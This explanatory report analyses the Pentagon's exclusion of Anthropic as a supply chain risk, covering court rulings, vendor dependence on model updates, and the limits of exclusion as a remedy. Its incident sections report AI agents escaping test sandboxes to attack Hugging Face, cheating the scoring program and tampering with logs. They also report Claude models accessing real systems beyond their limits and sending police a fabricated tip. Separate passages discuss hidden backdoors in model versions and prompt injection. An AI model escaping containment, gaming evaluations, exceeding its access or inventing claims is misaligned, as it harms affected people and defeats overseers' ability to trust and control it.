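Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The evidence supports him for a copy that the Pentagon has already installed, but his answer does not cover what Anthropic might train into the next one. A better reply is that Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions in the contract, where it could not enforce them technically, and had removed refusals when it retrained Claude Gov. These facts do not guarantee what a later version would do, but they make it less likely that Anthropic was about to hide new limits in the model.

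### Is a new model different from any other update?

Lin thought the Pentagon's worry would apply to many suppliers of military information technology, since they too could use an update to slip in an unwanted function. She is right that this kind of dependence is common, but updates to models differ from updates to other software in ways that support each side's argument.

A new version of a model is harder to inspect than a typical software update. The software update changes part of a program, and an engineer with the source code can compare the old and new lines. A new version of Claude replaces all the weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will refuse requests that the old version accepted. The customer has to compare how the two versions behave, so each update is more like buying a new product.

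On the other hand, customers can postpone a new model more easily than a software update. They can seldom leave ordinary software unpatched for long, because attackers learn to exploit its known flaws. A model that sorts intercepted messages well in March will sort similar messages equally well in September. Attackers may find new ways to trick it, and it will lack information about recent events unless someone supplies it. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers can patch the software around the model without Anthropic's help.

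How much an old model's age matters depends on the job. Falling six months behind could be dangerous in cyber defence, where the opponent may have a newer model, but it may hardly matter for summarising reports.

Katsas's standard is also too strict for any supplier to meet. Suppose a vendor releases a version every six months and the Pentagon spends two months testing each one. Each version is then two months old when it enters service and eight months old when the next one replaces it. If AI becomes "totally different" in three months, the model is out of date for five of its six months in service, even if the vendor and the Pentagon never disagree. If the Pentagon rejects one release and waits for the next, the old version stays in service until it is 14 months old. The longer wait is a real drawback, but it extends a delay that all careful buyers accept.

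### Does the power to decline a version answer the worry?

Suppose the Pentagon is running version 4 of a model when the vendor offers version 5, which is better at most tasks but refuses to help select bombing targets. Testers who try that task will see the refusal almost immediately. The Pentagon can keep its operations running on version 4 while it asks the vendor for a change and starts looking for another supplier.

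The vendor in this example has bargaining power, like a shipyard or engine maker that is hard to replace, and the Pentagon may strongly dislike that. Joel Thayer of AFPI criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders who have built their routines around one model do need to know whether next year's version will suit them. On a closed network, though, the model they have today will keep working, so the uncertainty is about future supply.

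Suppose the vendor hides the restriction, so that version 5 gives subtly bad advice only when a prompt describes a strike on one country. The testers will probably miss it, and then the Pentagon won't know to use its power to decline the version. Both exclusion statutes describe this danger. To guard against it, the Pentagon would have to rely on evidence about the vendor, and Lin found no such evidence against Anthropic.

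The Pentagon's power to decline new versions also affects whether it had to act quickly. Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, instead of taking a milder step, because it needed to move fast. The risk of a remote shut-off would have been a good reason for speed. But if the danger lay in the next version, the Pentagon could have refused to install it while hearing Anthropic's side. Lin made this point when she held that worries about future models were not urgent enough to justify excluding the company without a hearing. The least convincing part of the D.C. Circuit majority's opinion is that it accepted the need for speed while basing the danger largely on future versions.

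### The comparison with antivirus software

Antivirus software gives its maker nearly all the control that Anthropic lacks over Claude Gov. The program downloads updates automatically, often several times a day, so customers can't test each one first. It may also send suspicious files back to the maker for analysis.

Antivirus customers pay mostly for the software's connection to its vendor, which delivers updates. Without those updates, the software stays as it was, as happened to Kaspersky's in America after September 2024. A customer might also fail to notice one missing virus update, whereas the Pentagon would notice if Anthropic failed to deliver a new model.

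A hosted model is much closer to antivirus software, since it sends data to the vendor and can change between requests. An ordinary chatbot has access only to what users send it, but a model working as an agent may be able to open files and run commands, which gives it some of the same access as a virus scanner.

A hosted service therefore comes closest to the threat Congress had in mind when a hostile government can command the company that runs it, as with DeepSeek's own app. An American vendor has the same technical control over its hosted service, but for an American agency, no foreign government can command that vendor. A commercial cloud falls between a hosted service and a closed network, depending on what the cloud company lets the developer see and change.

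Claude Gov and downloaded weights are more like a sealed component that someone might have tampered with at the factory. The exclusion statutes cover tampering during design and manufacture, so they can still apply to these models. But an official who excludes one needs a reason to think it already contains something hidden, because the vendor cannot tamper with it after delivery.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

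Anthropic argued in its brief that Hegseth had failed to consider narrower purchasing decisions and "operational controls" before excluding the company. Several technical measures would have reduced the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic but not ended it.

With a fixed version, the customer keeps using a model it has tested until it chooses to replace it, and keeps the old version installed in case the new one works poorly. Claude Gov already worked largely this way. A hosted service can offer something similar by letting customers choose a version, but the vendor can still retire that version. The Pentagon's 180-day phase-out suggests it considered a fixed version tolerable for some months.

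An agency can keep two companies' models approved and ready for the same work. If each vendor's next version has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, and the two chances are independent, both will be unacceptable only 1% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because American developers train their models to refuse many of the same things. The agency also has to pay for a second round of testing and adapt its software to both models. Still, this is probably the best remedy for the problem the D.C. Circuit described, since a buyer with a working alternative can turn down a bad version without falling behind. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, and if he was right, its dependence on the next Claude was already limited.

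**Notice of changes.** The vendor tells the customer what it has changed in training, especially any new refusals, and leaves time for tests before the old version goes. The testers can then run the same mission prompts through both versions. If the old model refuses 20 of 10,000 prompts and the new one refuses 300, they will know where to look. A dishonest vendor could leave a change out of its notice, but a restriction that affected everyday work would still appear in the comparison. (How to write such a duty into a contract is a separate matter.)

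A customer that holds a model's weights and has the right to modify them can run the model indefinitely and fine-tune it to remove refusals the customer dislikes. This would take skilled staff, and the fine-tuning might damage the model in other ways. Developers of closed models have good reason to resist handing over weights, because the weights are their most valuable asset and a thief could copy them in full. They would also lose any assurance that the model will keep its safety training.

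A developer might more readily accept escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of the weights and releases it to the customer if the developer withdraws. The Pentagon could then keep its current model even if the relationship ended, but it would still need Anthropic or a competitor for newer models.

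## Which frontier AI risks do these laws not reach?

Escrow and a second vendor help a customer manage risks to its own copy of a model, but many of the most serious AI risks have little to do with that copy. A criminal might use the model against somebody else, or the developer might lose control of it before selling it to anyone. An agency does not protect itself from either risk by excluding the developer from its supply chain.

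Exclusion works best when somebody hostile might interfere with a product, an agency or its contractors buy or use that product, and the buyer has a substitute without the same problem. The statutes don't mention substitutes, but without one the risk remains after a ban. Commerce can stop private sales under the ICTS rules only if the product also has a link to a foreign adversary. Each of the risks below lacks at least one of these conditions.

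| Risk | What is missing | What exclusion could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Users misuse a model** | A relevant purchase: the attackers get the model without the agency | Very little |
| **A model does harm that nobody intended** | A hostile actor, and often a better substitute | Take the model out of one agency's systems |
| **An accident in a laboratory before any sale** | A purchase, and usually a hostile actor | Nothing directly |
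| **Thieves copy the weights** | A relevant purchase: the thief is hostile, but the supplier is the victim | Keep out later versions that an intruder might have altered |
| **Developers rush to beat each other** | A hostile actor, and a substitute from outside the race | Reduce one competitor's revenue |

Commerce also can't use the ICTS rules for any row of the table when the developer is American and has no tie to a foreign adversary, because the rules require such a tie.

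### Misuse, theft and haste

In cases of misuse, the hostile people are the model's users, not its suppliers. If a gang uses an American model to write convincing phishing emails to Treasury staff, the Treasury can't protect itself by cancelling its own subscription. Commerce could do more about a Chinese model, since one of its tests is whether there is an undue risk of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. But a ban on American transactions wouldn't stop a gang in another country from downloading the weights.

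In its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the technology has obvious potential for misuse and described the restrictions Anthropic uses to reduce that potential. The majority then counted restrictions of this kind as support for finding a supply chain risk. On that reading, section 4713 does not address misuse by outsiders and can penalise a supplier for safeguarding against it.

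An agency could also misuse a model itself. Amodei worried that officials might use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The exclusion statutes are meant to protect the agency, and they let its head exclude suppliers, so they offer no help against an agency that misuses what it buys.

Theft of weights looks more like the spying that Congress had in mind, because the likeliest thieves include foreign intelligence services. But once a thief has copied the weights, excluding the developer doesn't recover the copy. An agency might still have a good reason to avoid a developer with poor security, since an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to alter the next version. Section 4713 covers that danger, because "any person" includes an intruder. However, a company with no prospect of government work has less reason to accept security vetting like Anthropic's.

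Competition among developers is the hardest risk to fit into these laws. A developer that fears losing its lead may shorten its tests or release a model it doesn't understand well, even if nobody involved is hostile. An agency that switches vendors is still buying from a company under the same competitive pressure. Excluding a vendor could even make the risk slightly worse, because rivals will compete for its contracts and the buyer will want a replacement quickly.

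### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym and had put them in separate sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate the programs inside them.

Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated with two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four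 hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

If every federal agency had excluded OpenAI on July 1, federal employees would have lost access to the models OpenAI sells, but the evaluation would still have gone ahead. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release, so there was no sale for agencies to refuse.

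An agency could still learn something from the incident about the products it does buy. Models from one developer often share training methods, so a buyer of OpenAI's agents had good reason to test whether they would also tamper with logs. If they did, the agency could buy from another company whose agents didn't.

The statutes cover products that endanger the systems containing them, and they make no provision for punishing carelessness elsewhere. The threat of losing valuable federal contracts might still make laboratories more careful, but it would also give them a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI published its own account and let outside investigators work on its premises for six days. It might have been less forthcoming if officials could have used the findings to exclude it.

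The break-in might have become an ordinary supply chain problem if an intruder had altered the models that Hugging Face distributes. RUSI describes an attack of this kind on conventional software, the "Shai-Hulud" attack of 2025, in which attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages in a public registry and routine updates spread the attack to as many as 25,000 projects. If something similar had happened here, an agency could have used section 4713 to exclude Hugging Face or the companies selling the altered models, even though they would have been victims of the attack.

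### Claude on real websites

In late July, Anthropic also disclosed that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told the White House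 and the agencies involved, and said the cases it had found so far did minimal harm.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although it had seen nobody.

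When Anthropic published these cases, the Pentagon had been excluding the company under section 4713 for seven months. That exclusion controls what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, but not which websites Claude visits from a computer at Anthropic. Even if every police department and federal agency had removed Claude from its own machines, Claude could still have filled in the forms on their public websites.

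The definitions don't fit these cases well either. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might interfere with a product, and section 4713 requires a "person" who might do so, but a model is not legally a person. An official could name Anthropic as the person, arguing that its training produced the behaviour. But the D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, which does not fit a developer well when its model did something the developer was trying to prevent.

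Section 4713 does fit a related danger, in which an outsider plants instructions on a web page and an agency's AI agent follows them, because a person has then manipulated how the product operates. An agency could reasonably exclude a model that outsiders can easily hijack, provided the replacement is harder to hijack.

The first remedy in the October cases came from the developer, Anthropic, which cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The White House also directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS. Both measures apply at the developer's end, where the accidents happened, whereas an exclusion applies at the customer's end. But researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident doubt that tighter security alone will prevent similar ones as agents become more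 capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### When every model has the same flaw

The government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. This concession was about the technology, and the government did not say it trusted Anthropic as much as other vendors. The concession is still a serious problem for exclusion as a remedy.

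Excluding a product reduces risk only to the extent that its replacement is safer. If the old model takes a harmful action in a fraction *p* of tasks and the new one in a fraction *q*, switching prevents *N*(*p* − *q*) harmful actions over *N* tasks, which is zero when *p* and *q* are equal.

Suppose an agency gives its AI agents 100,000 tasks a year, and every vendor's model does something harmful once in 20,000 tasks. The agency should expect five harmful actions a year. It should still expect five if it excludes its vendor and moves all the work to a competitor, or if it divides the work between two vendors. But if it keeps its vendor and has a person approve any step that can't be undone, and this prevents half of the harmful actions, the expected number falls to two and a half. In this example, the less intrusive measure reduces the risk more than exclusion does.

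Some real models are more flawed than others. Agents built on a DeepSeek model were so easy to hijack in the Commerce Department's tests that replacing the model would prevent a good deal of harm. An agency can act on such differences by setting a minimum test score for every bidder, without accusing anyone of being a security threat.

The evidence suggests that accidents like those in July and October are a problem the leading developers share. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. Incident rates may well differ between companies, but a buyer won't find a vendor whose agents never misbehave.

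Some judges saw the opacity of AI models as a reason to support the Pentagon. At the oral argument in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Katsas said that it "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government. Both descriptions are true of Claude and of the model that will replace it, so on their own they support keeping all such models out of certain jobs. Anthropic had asked for something similar when it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

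### Trust as a difference between vendors

The government replies that two identical machines can carry different risks if their makers have different intentions. A buyer may reasonably accept a product from a friendly maker and refuse the same product from a hostile one, and the maker matters more the harder the product is to inspect. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and pointed to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture", according to Axios.

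The same arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose sabotage would do as much damage as 10,000 ordinary accidents, because it would come in the middle of a battle. Suppose also that an official puts the chance of sabotage in a given year at one in 1,000 for vendor A and one in 10,000 for vendor B. The expected damage from sabotage is then equal to ten accidents a year with A and one with B. Adding the five ordinary accidents gives totals of 15 and six. Switching to B therefore removes more than half of the expected damage, even though the technology is identical.

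That calculation depends on the estimate of one in 1,000. If the official has no better reason to suspect A than B, the two chances should be equal and the benefit disappears. The Pentagon's case failed at this step in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Lin saw no reason to infer planned sabotage from an open dispute.

Open disagreement is rather weak evidence of secret sabotage. A vendor that planned to tamper with the Pentagon's software would do better to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposed, win the contract and avoid attention. A chief executive's agreement with the Pentagon also would not stop a spy on the engineering staff. Public disagreement is much better evidence that the vendor will openly refuse a request later. Such a refusal would be a real problem for a military customer, but the customer would usually know about it when it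 happened.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that didn't trust the model could decline to do business with the company. The government had told Lin that ordinary purchasing decisions wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontracts.

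### What a buyer gives up

Excluding a supplier can also weaken security, because the excluded model may be the best one for defence. Suppose the strongest model would find 700 undiscovered flaws in an agency's software, and the next best would find only 500 of those. An agency that excludes the strongest model would miss 200 flaws that an attacker with access to that model could find. The administration apparently recognised this problem, since it was working out how to use Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence while its lawyers defended the ban.

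Procurement law doesn't bind attackers, who can subscribe to a model under a false name or download an open-weight one. The order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies left the model's weights online, so it did not reduce the hacking ability available to criminals. A government security team that wants to study the model those criminals use may now need an exception.

Each exclusion also leaves the government dependent on fewer suppliers. RUSI's commentary argues that with advanced chips, the small number of suppliers is a bigger problem than whether any one of them is trusted. Its example is Nexperia, a chipmaker with a factory in Europe. After the Dutch government moved to take control of that factory, export controls on Nexperia's chips from China disrupted the car industry. A security measure can therefore cause the shortage that a government fears. Only a few companies make frontier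 models, so an agency that excludes one of them has fewer alternatives if another has an outage or a serious flaw.

Despite these drawbacks, an agency should exclude a stronger model and use a weaker one if the stronger one is likely to serve an enemy's interests. But an official who considers only the danger of keeping a supplier will exclude suppliers too readily.

### What the laws cover well

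The exclusion powers still suit the dangers Congress wrote them for. According to Lawfare, Congress passed what is now section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. Lawfare describes terms in the statute such as "sabotage" and "subvert" as "espionage verbs". The Senate report that Lin quotes also mentions counterfeit and malicious code that suppliers might introduce. AI models, like routers, can carry that kind of threat.

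Sabotage by a hostile state is the clearest case of a risk these laws do reach. If Chinese intelligence ordered a developer to plant a backdoor in a model meant for an American weapons system, the case would involve a hostile actor, a foreign link and a purchase that officials could block. Tests would probably miss the backdoor, but officials wouldn't need to find it in advance, because the state's power over the developer would be reason enough to choose another vendor.

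Covert data extraction is nearly as clear a case, at least under section 4713, which mentions it explicitly. A foreign intelligence service could copy what users send to a hosted model without changing how the model behaves, so users would notice nothing to complain about. Dropping the service would protect an agency's new material, but not what it has already sent.

The laws also suit the risk of depending on a supplier that a hostile state can compel. Suppose a contractor that schedules military cargo relies on a model hosted in China. The service may work perfectly for years, and then Beijing may order the provider to shut it off during a crisis over Taiwan. The military agency has to replace the service before the crisis, while it still has time to test an alternative.

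The argument from shared flaws is weak in these cases. An American model may be as opaque and accident-prone as a Chinese one, but Beijing can't order its developer to hand over an agency's prompts, so changing suppliers removes almost all of that risk.

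## Can these powers be used to punish a developer for its safety limits?

The speed and secrecy that help the Pentagon act against a supplier Beijing controls would also help an official who wanted to punish an American company. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. A month later the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain for refusing a contract term, but that term would have removed the company's two remaining limits on military use. So on the appeals court's account, too, Anthropic was excluded for keeping those limits.

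### Why the powers are easy to misuse

The D.C. Circuit reads "manipulate" in section 4713 so broadly that an official with a grudge could easily find a legal ground for acting against almost any developer that restricts its model.

Judges are also reluctant to question a decision once an official has called it a matter of national security, with good reason, because they know much less about military risks and a mistake could lead to deaths. At the oral argument in May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They also suggested that the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough to find a risk, according to Bloomberg Government. Honest officials need that latitude, but if a court doesn't ask why an official distrusts a vendor, it can't tell whether the official is acting out of revenge.

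Lin asked the government's lawyer whether an agency would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if it ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer to the hypothetical. Lin thought the Supreme Court had settled the question long ago.

Officials can also act before the supplier knows why. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) was notified of the section 4713 exclusion on March 4 but did not receive the determination until March 19. In the meantime, it had to try to reassure customers without having read the determination.

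A designation harms a company mostly through its customers outside the government. A company that loses one buyer can look for others, but a public finding that it endangers national security reaches all of them at once. Several law firms suggested in client alerts that Pentagon contractors might do best to re-evaluate their relationship with Anthropic. An official can therefore cause large losses before any court decides whether the finding was lawful.

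### The evidence of retaliation

Under the test Lin applied, a company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The burden then shifts to the government, which must prove that it would have done the same thing, not merely that it could have, if the company had kept quiet.

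The government argued that the case was about a contract, not speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise questions of great public importance, and that Anthropic had been arguing publicly about the proper limits on the government's use of AI. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, so the case depended mainly on the government's motive.

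In a post on February 27, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" and promised the troops "a better and more patriotic service". He published it before anyone had written the findings the statute requires. Lin thought this order made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

But the posts are less conclusive than Lin suggests. President Trump's post complained that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution", which is an objection to the contract. Both men accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, partly because the private talks had been so polite, but the phrase could equally describe a supplier that refuses to give way on its terms.

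Emil Michael's risk memorandum, which was meant to justify the designation, is harder for the government to explain. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He thus officially counted the company's public comments against it.

The timing supports both sides. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's term in private for weeks, and nobody in the government's file mentioned a supply chain risk until news of the dispute got out. But the company had also campaigned publicly for AI safety for years, and the government took no action until Anthropic refused the term. Lin also stressed that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had already set that day as the deadline, so they might have come then regardless of what Amodei published.

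Lin also cited conduct that she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to compel the company to supply under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

Michael's March 4 email telling Amodei that they were "very close" is even odder, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a blog commentary, quotes the legal journalist Roger Parloff, who places the email hours before Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating privately while punishing Anthropic publicly, and might have quietly signed a deal once the punishment was over.

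Anthropic later briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company, and then gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office began setting up rules so that agencies could use Mythos.

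How damaging this conduct is depends on what the Pentagon was supposed to be afraid of.

| What the government did | If it feared secret sabotage | If it feared open refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act** | Hard to explain, because a saboteur would be making the product | Makes sense, because the order would remove the restrictions |
| **Kept Claude in use for up to six months** | Hard to explain | Tolerable, because officials knew the existing restrictions |
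| **Went on negotiating after the designation** | Hard to explain | Makes sense, because new terms might solve the problem |
| **Discussed using Mythos** | Hard to explain | Partly makes sense, because cyber defence need not involve either prohibited use |
| **Counted hostile press comments as a risk** | Makes some sense, as a warning sign | Hard to explain, because a private refusal would cause the same problem |

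A fear of open refusals explains most of the government's behaviour. It does not explain Michael's complaints about the press, unless he thought a company that had taken a public stand would find it harder to back down. It also did little to help the government in Lin's court, because she read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage.

### The appeals court's answer

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term the department "deemed essential".

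Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding. He told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by a certain hour or face a designation, and nothing in the undisputed account of the meeting suggests that he also told it to stop talking to reporters.

The two courts described the speech differently, and their conclusions depended largely on those descriptions. The majority asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". The answer to that question is fairly clearly no, because Anthropic had held those views throughout the two years in which the Pentagon was a satisfied customer. Lin asked whether the government had punished the company for publicly disputing the Pentagon's own position on AI, and Michael came close to admitting this in his memorandum.

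The two courts were also judging different acts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explained in April that neither was reviewing the other's decision. Lin had before her the President's order to every agency, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, and the government conceded that she should consider all three together. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713, which concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors buy for Pentagon work.

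That difference affects the legal test. When the government acts as an employer or buyer, courts give it more freedom to respond to what its employees and contractors say, weighing the speaker's rights against the government's practical needs. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because the February posts went far beyond choosing a supplier, and added that the government would have failed it anyway. An exclusion from Pentagon purchasing, by itself, looks much more like a buyer's decision.

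The burden of proof can decide a case with mixed motives. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon would have designated Anthropic even if the company had stayed silent. Anthropic wins if the government has to prove that it would have made the designation anyway, as Lin required, and loses if the company has to prove that the government would not have.

A judge deciding a constitutional claim can look outside the agency's record, so Lin also considered the undisputed account of the February meeting, the March 4 email and the evidence about Mythos. She said the Pentagon's record alone contained significant evidence of pretext.

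Each court may be right about part of what happened. A refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude and want it out of its contractors' military work, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor could not use it to write advertisements. However, the same officials took all these steps within a week, so it is hard to believe that punishment motivated the wider measures but not the narrower one.

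A defender of the exclusion would call it preventive rather than punitive, as the court in the Kaspersky case did with Congress's ban. One test is what the official would have accepted in exchange for dropping the measure, and Hegseth would have accepted Anthropic's signature. If the danger was that Anthropic's contract interfered with operations, a signature would have removed it. But if the danger was secret tampering, as the government later told Lin, a signature would not have protected against it, and the threat of exclusion was a way to get Anthropic to sign.

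The majority's finding is in one way more worrying for other developers than Lin's. Her ruling protects a company that talks about its safety limits. Under the majority's ruling, a company that refused the same term without speaking publicly could also lose its Pentagon business, and it would have no speech to base a claim on.

### Safeguards that failed

Congress attached conditions to both powers. The Pentagon met some of them in form only.

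Hegseth's documents repeat the statute's wording that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none contained the required discussion of alternatives. Michael later declared that the Pentagon had considered alternatives but did not name any. Lin inferred that Hegseth had recited the conclusion without making a reasoned decision. Leaving the discussion out of the notices also deprived Congress of its main chance to ask why the Pentagon could not simply change vendors.

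The under secretary for intelligence, who had no stake in the contract, should have written the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead. He later explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but he did not say that the regulation had changed or that the intelligence official was unavailable. He probably knew more about Claude and Anthropic than anyone in the intelligence office, but he was still negotiating with the company, and a finding that it was dangerous would strengthen his position.

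The assessment took one business day. The government argued that an official may favour an outcome before the paperwork is done, citing a Supreme Court decision that allows this. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

The two courts differed most sharply on notice. Lin held that a public label that also takes away a company's right to compete for government work deprives it of something the Constitution protects, so the government must hear from the company first unless there is a real emergency. She found no emergency, and secrecy did not explain the delay, because the government later filed its whole record on the public docket. A short conversation with Anthropic's engineers might have corrected Michael's belief that the company could switch Claude off during an operation.

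According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to move quickly justified acting before hearing from Anthropic, and treated any breach of the statute's notice rules as harmless.

Five weeks earlier, the same appeals court had treated a Chinese company more generously. Hesai, which makes laser sensors, had challenged its place on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". According to Lin, the court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The court did not assume that an earlier reply would have made no difference.

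The rulings can be reconciled because Anthropic had received some form of hearing by September and the majority accepted that its case was urgent. But the Hesai judges' reasoning still fits Anthropic's situation well, because Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before the company could reply.

Winning on procedure may not help a supplier much. The court sent Hesai's listing back to the Pentagon but left it in force in the meantime. Lin set aside Anthropic's section 3252 designation because she found that it also broke the statute's substantive limits.

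### The order to cut all ties

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and the military's suppliers went further than either statute. Read literally, it covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon, host Claude and own large stakes in Anthropic.

The government never defended the order's legality and conceded that no statute supported the ban. It asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no authority to order it. But Hegseth never withdrew the order. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

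Lin pointed out that the ban could work without any legal force, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly pass over companies that ignored it. Few firms that depend on military contracts would take that risk. A contractor reading the post on February 27 could not have known that the government would disown it in court, and it would have been reckless to assume so.

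### The cost to Anthropic and to debate

Anthropic's forecast of several billion dollars in lost revenue for 2026 assumed that all the measures would stay in force. The company produced the forecast to persuade a judge, although Lin treated it as unrebutted. Some losses had occurred by late March. The partner that switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and said that members might have to re-engineer products that contained work done with Claude.

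The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had blocked most of the measures from March 26. But the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic still grew. This suggests that a large developer can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, and that most of the feared damage would have come from the wider orders. A small company that sells mainly to the military would have little other revenue to fall back on.

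The evidence that the measures silenced anyone is weaker. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology's dangers. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Free speech groups that often disagree about politics, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic.

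These predictions come from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and the government pointed out that Anthropic itself kept speaking. But the legal test is only whether the measures would deter an ordinary speaker, which is sensible because people who have been deterred rarely say so publicly. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but the court's docket shows no brief from either company. The companies may have been afraid of the Pentagon, or content to see a competitor lose its contracts.

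Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Little reliable information about its terms came out in the case. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on. His account needs some caution, because he was describing a rival's contract on one of the worst days in his company's history. If the layer does restrict the model, the Pentagon accepted a kind of limit from OpenAI that it could now call a supply chain risk.

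### Who should decide?

The government argues that voters should choose who decides what the military may do with AI. If every vendor added its own rules, the limits on American surveillance would depend on which company had won the last contract, and might change when that company's leaders did.

Another vendor might set limits that supporters of Anthropic's two prohibitions would oppose. For example, a company with large investments in China might forbid the use of its model in the defence of Taiwan. Most critics of the designation would want the Pentagon to be able to remove that company quickly from its own systems and those of its contractors.

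The government also has a practical argument. AFPI argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". If a tool's maker can object to a mission, military planners have to keep a substitute ready for every task or accept that the tool might be unavailable when they need it.

The Pentagon believed this had already happened. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor running the software, about how Claude was used on January 3, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. A commander might answer that even a misunderstanding about whether the software may be used is a problem. A Lawfare analysis that predicted serious legal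 trouble for the designation still accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

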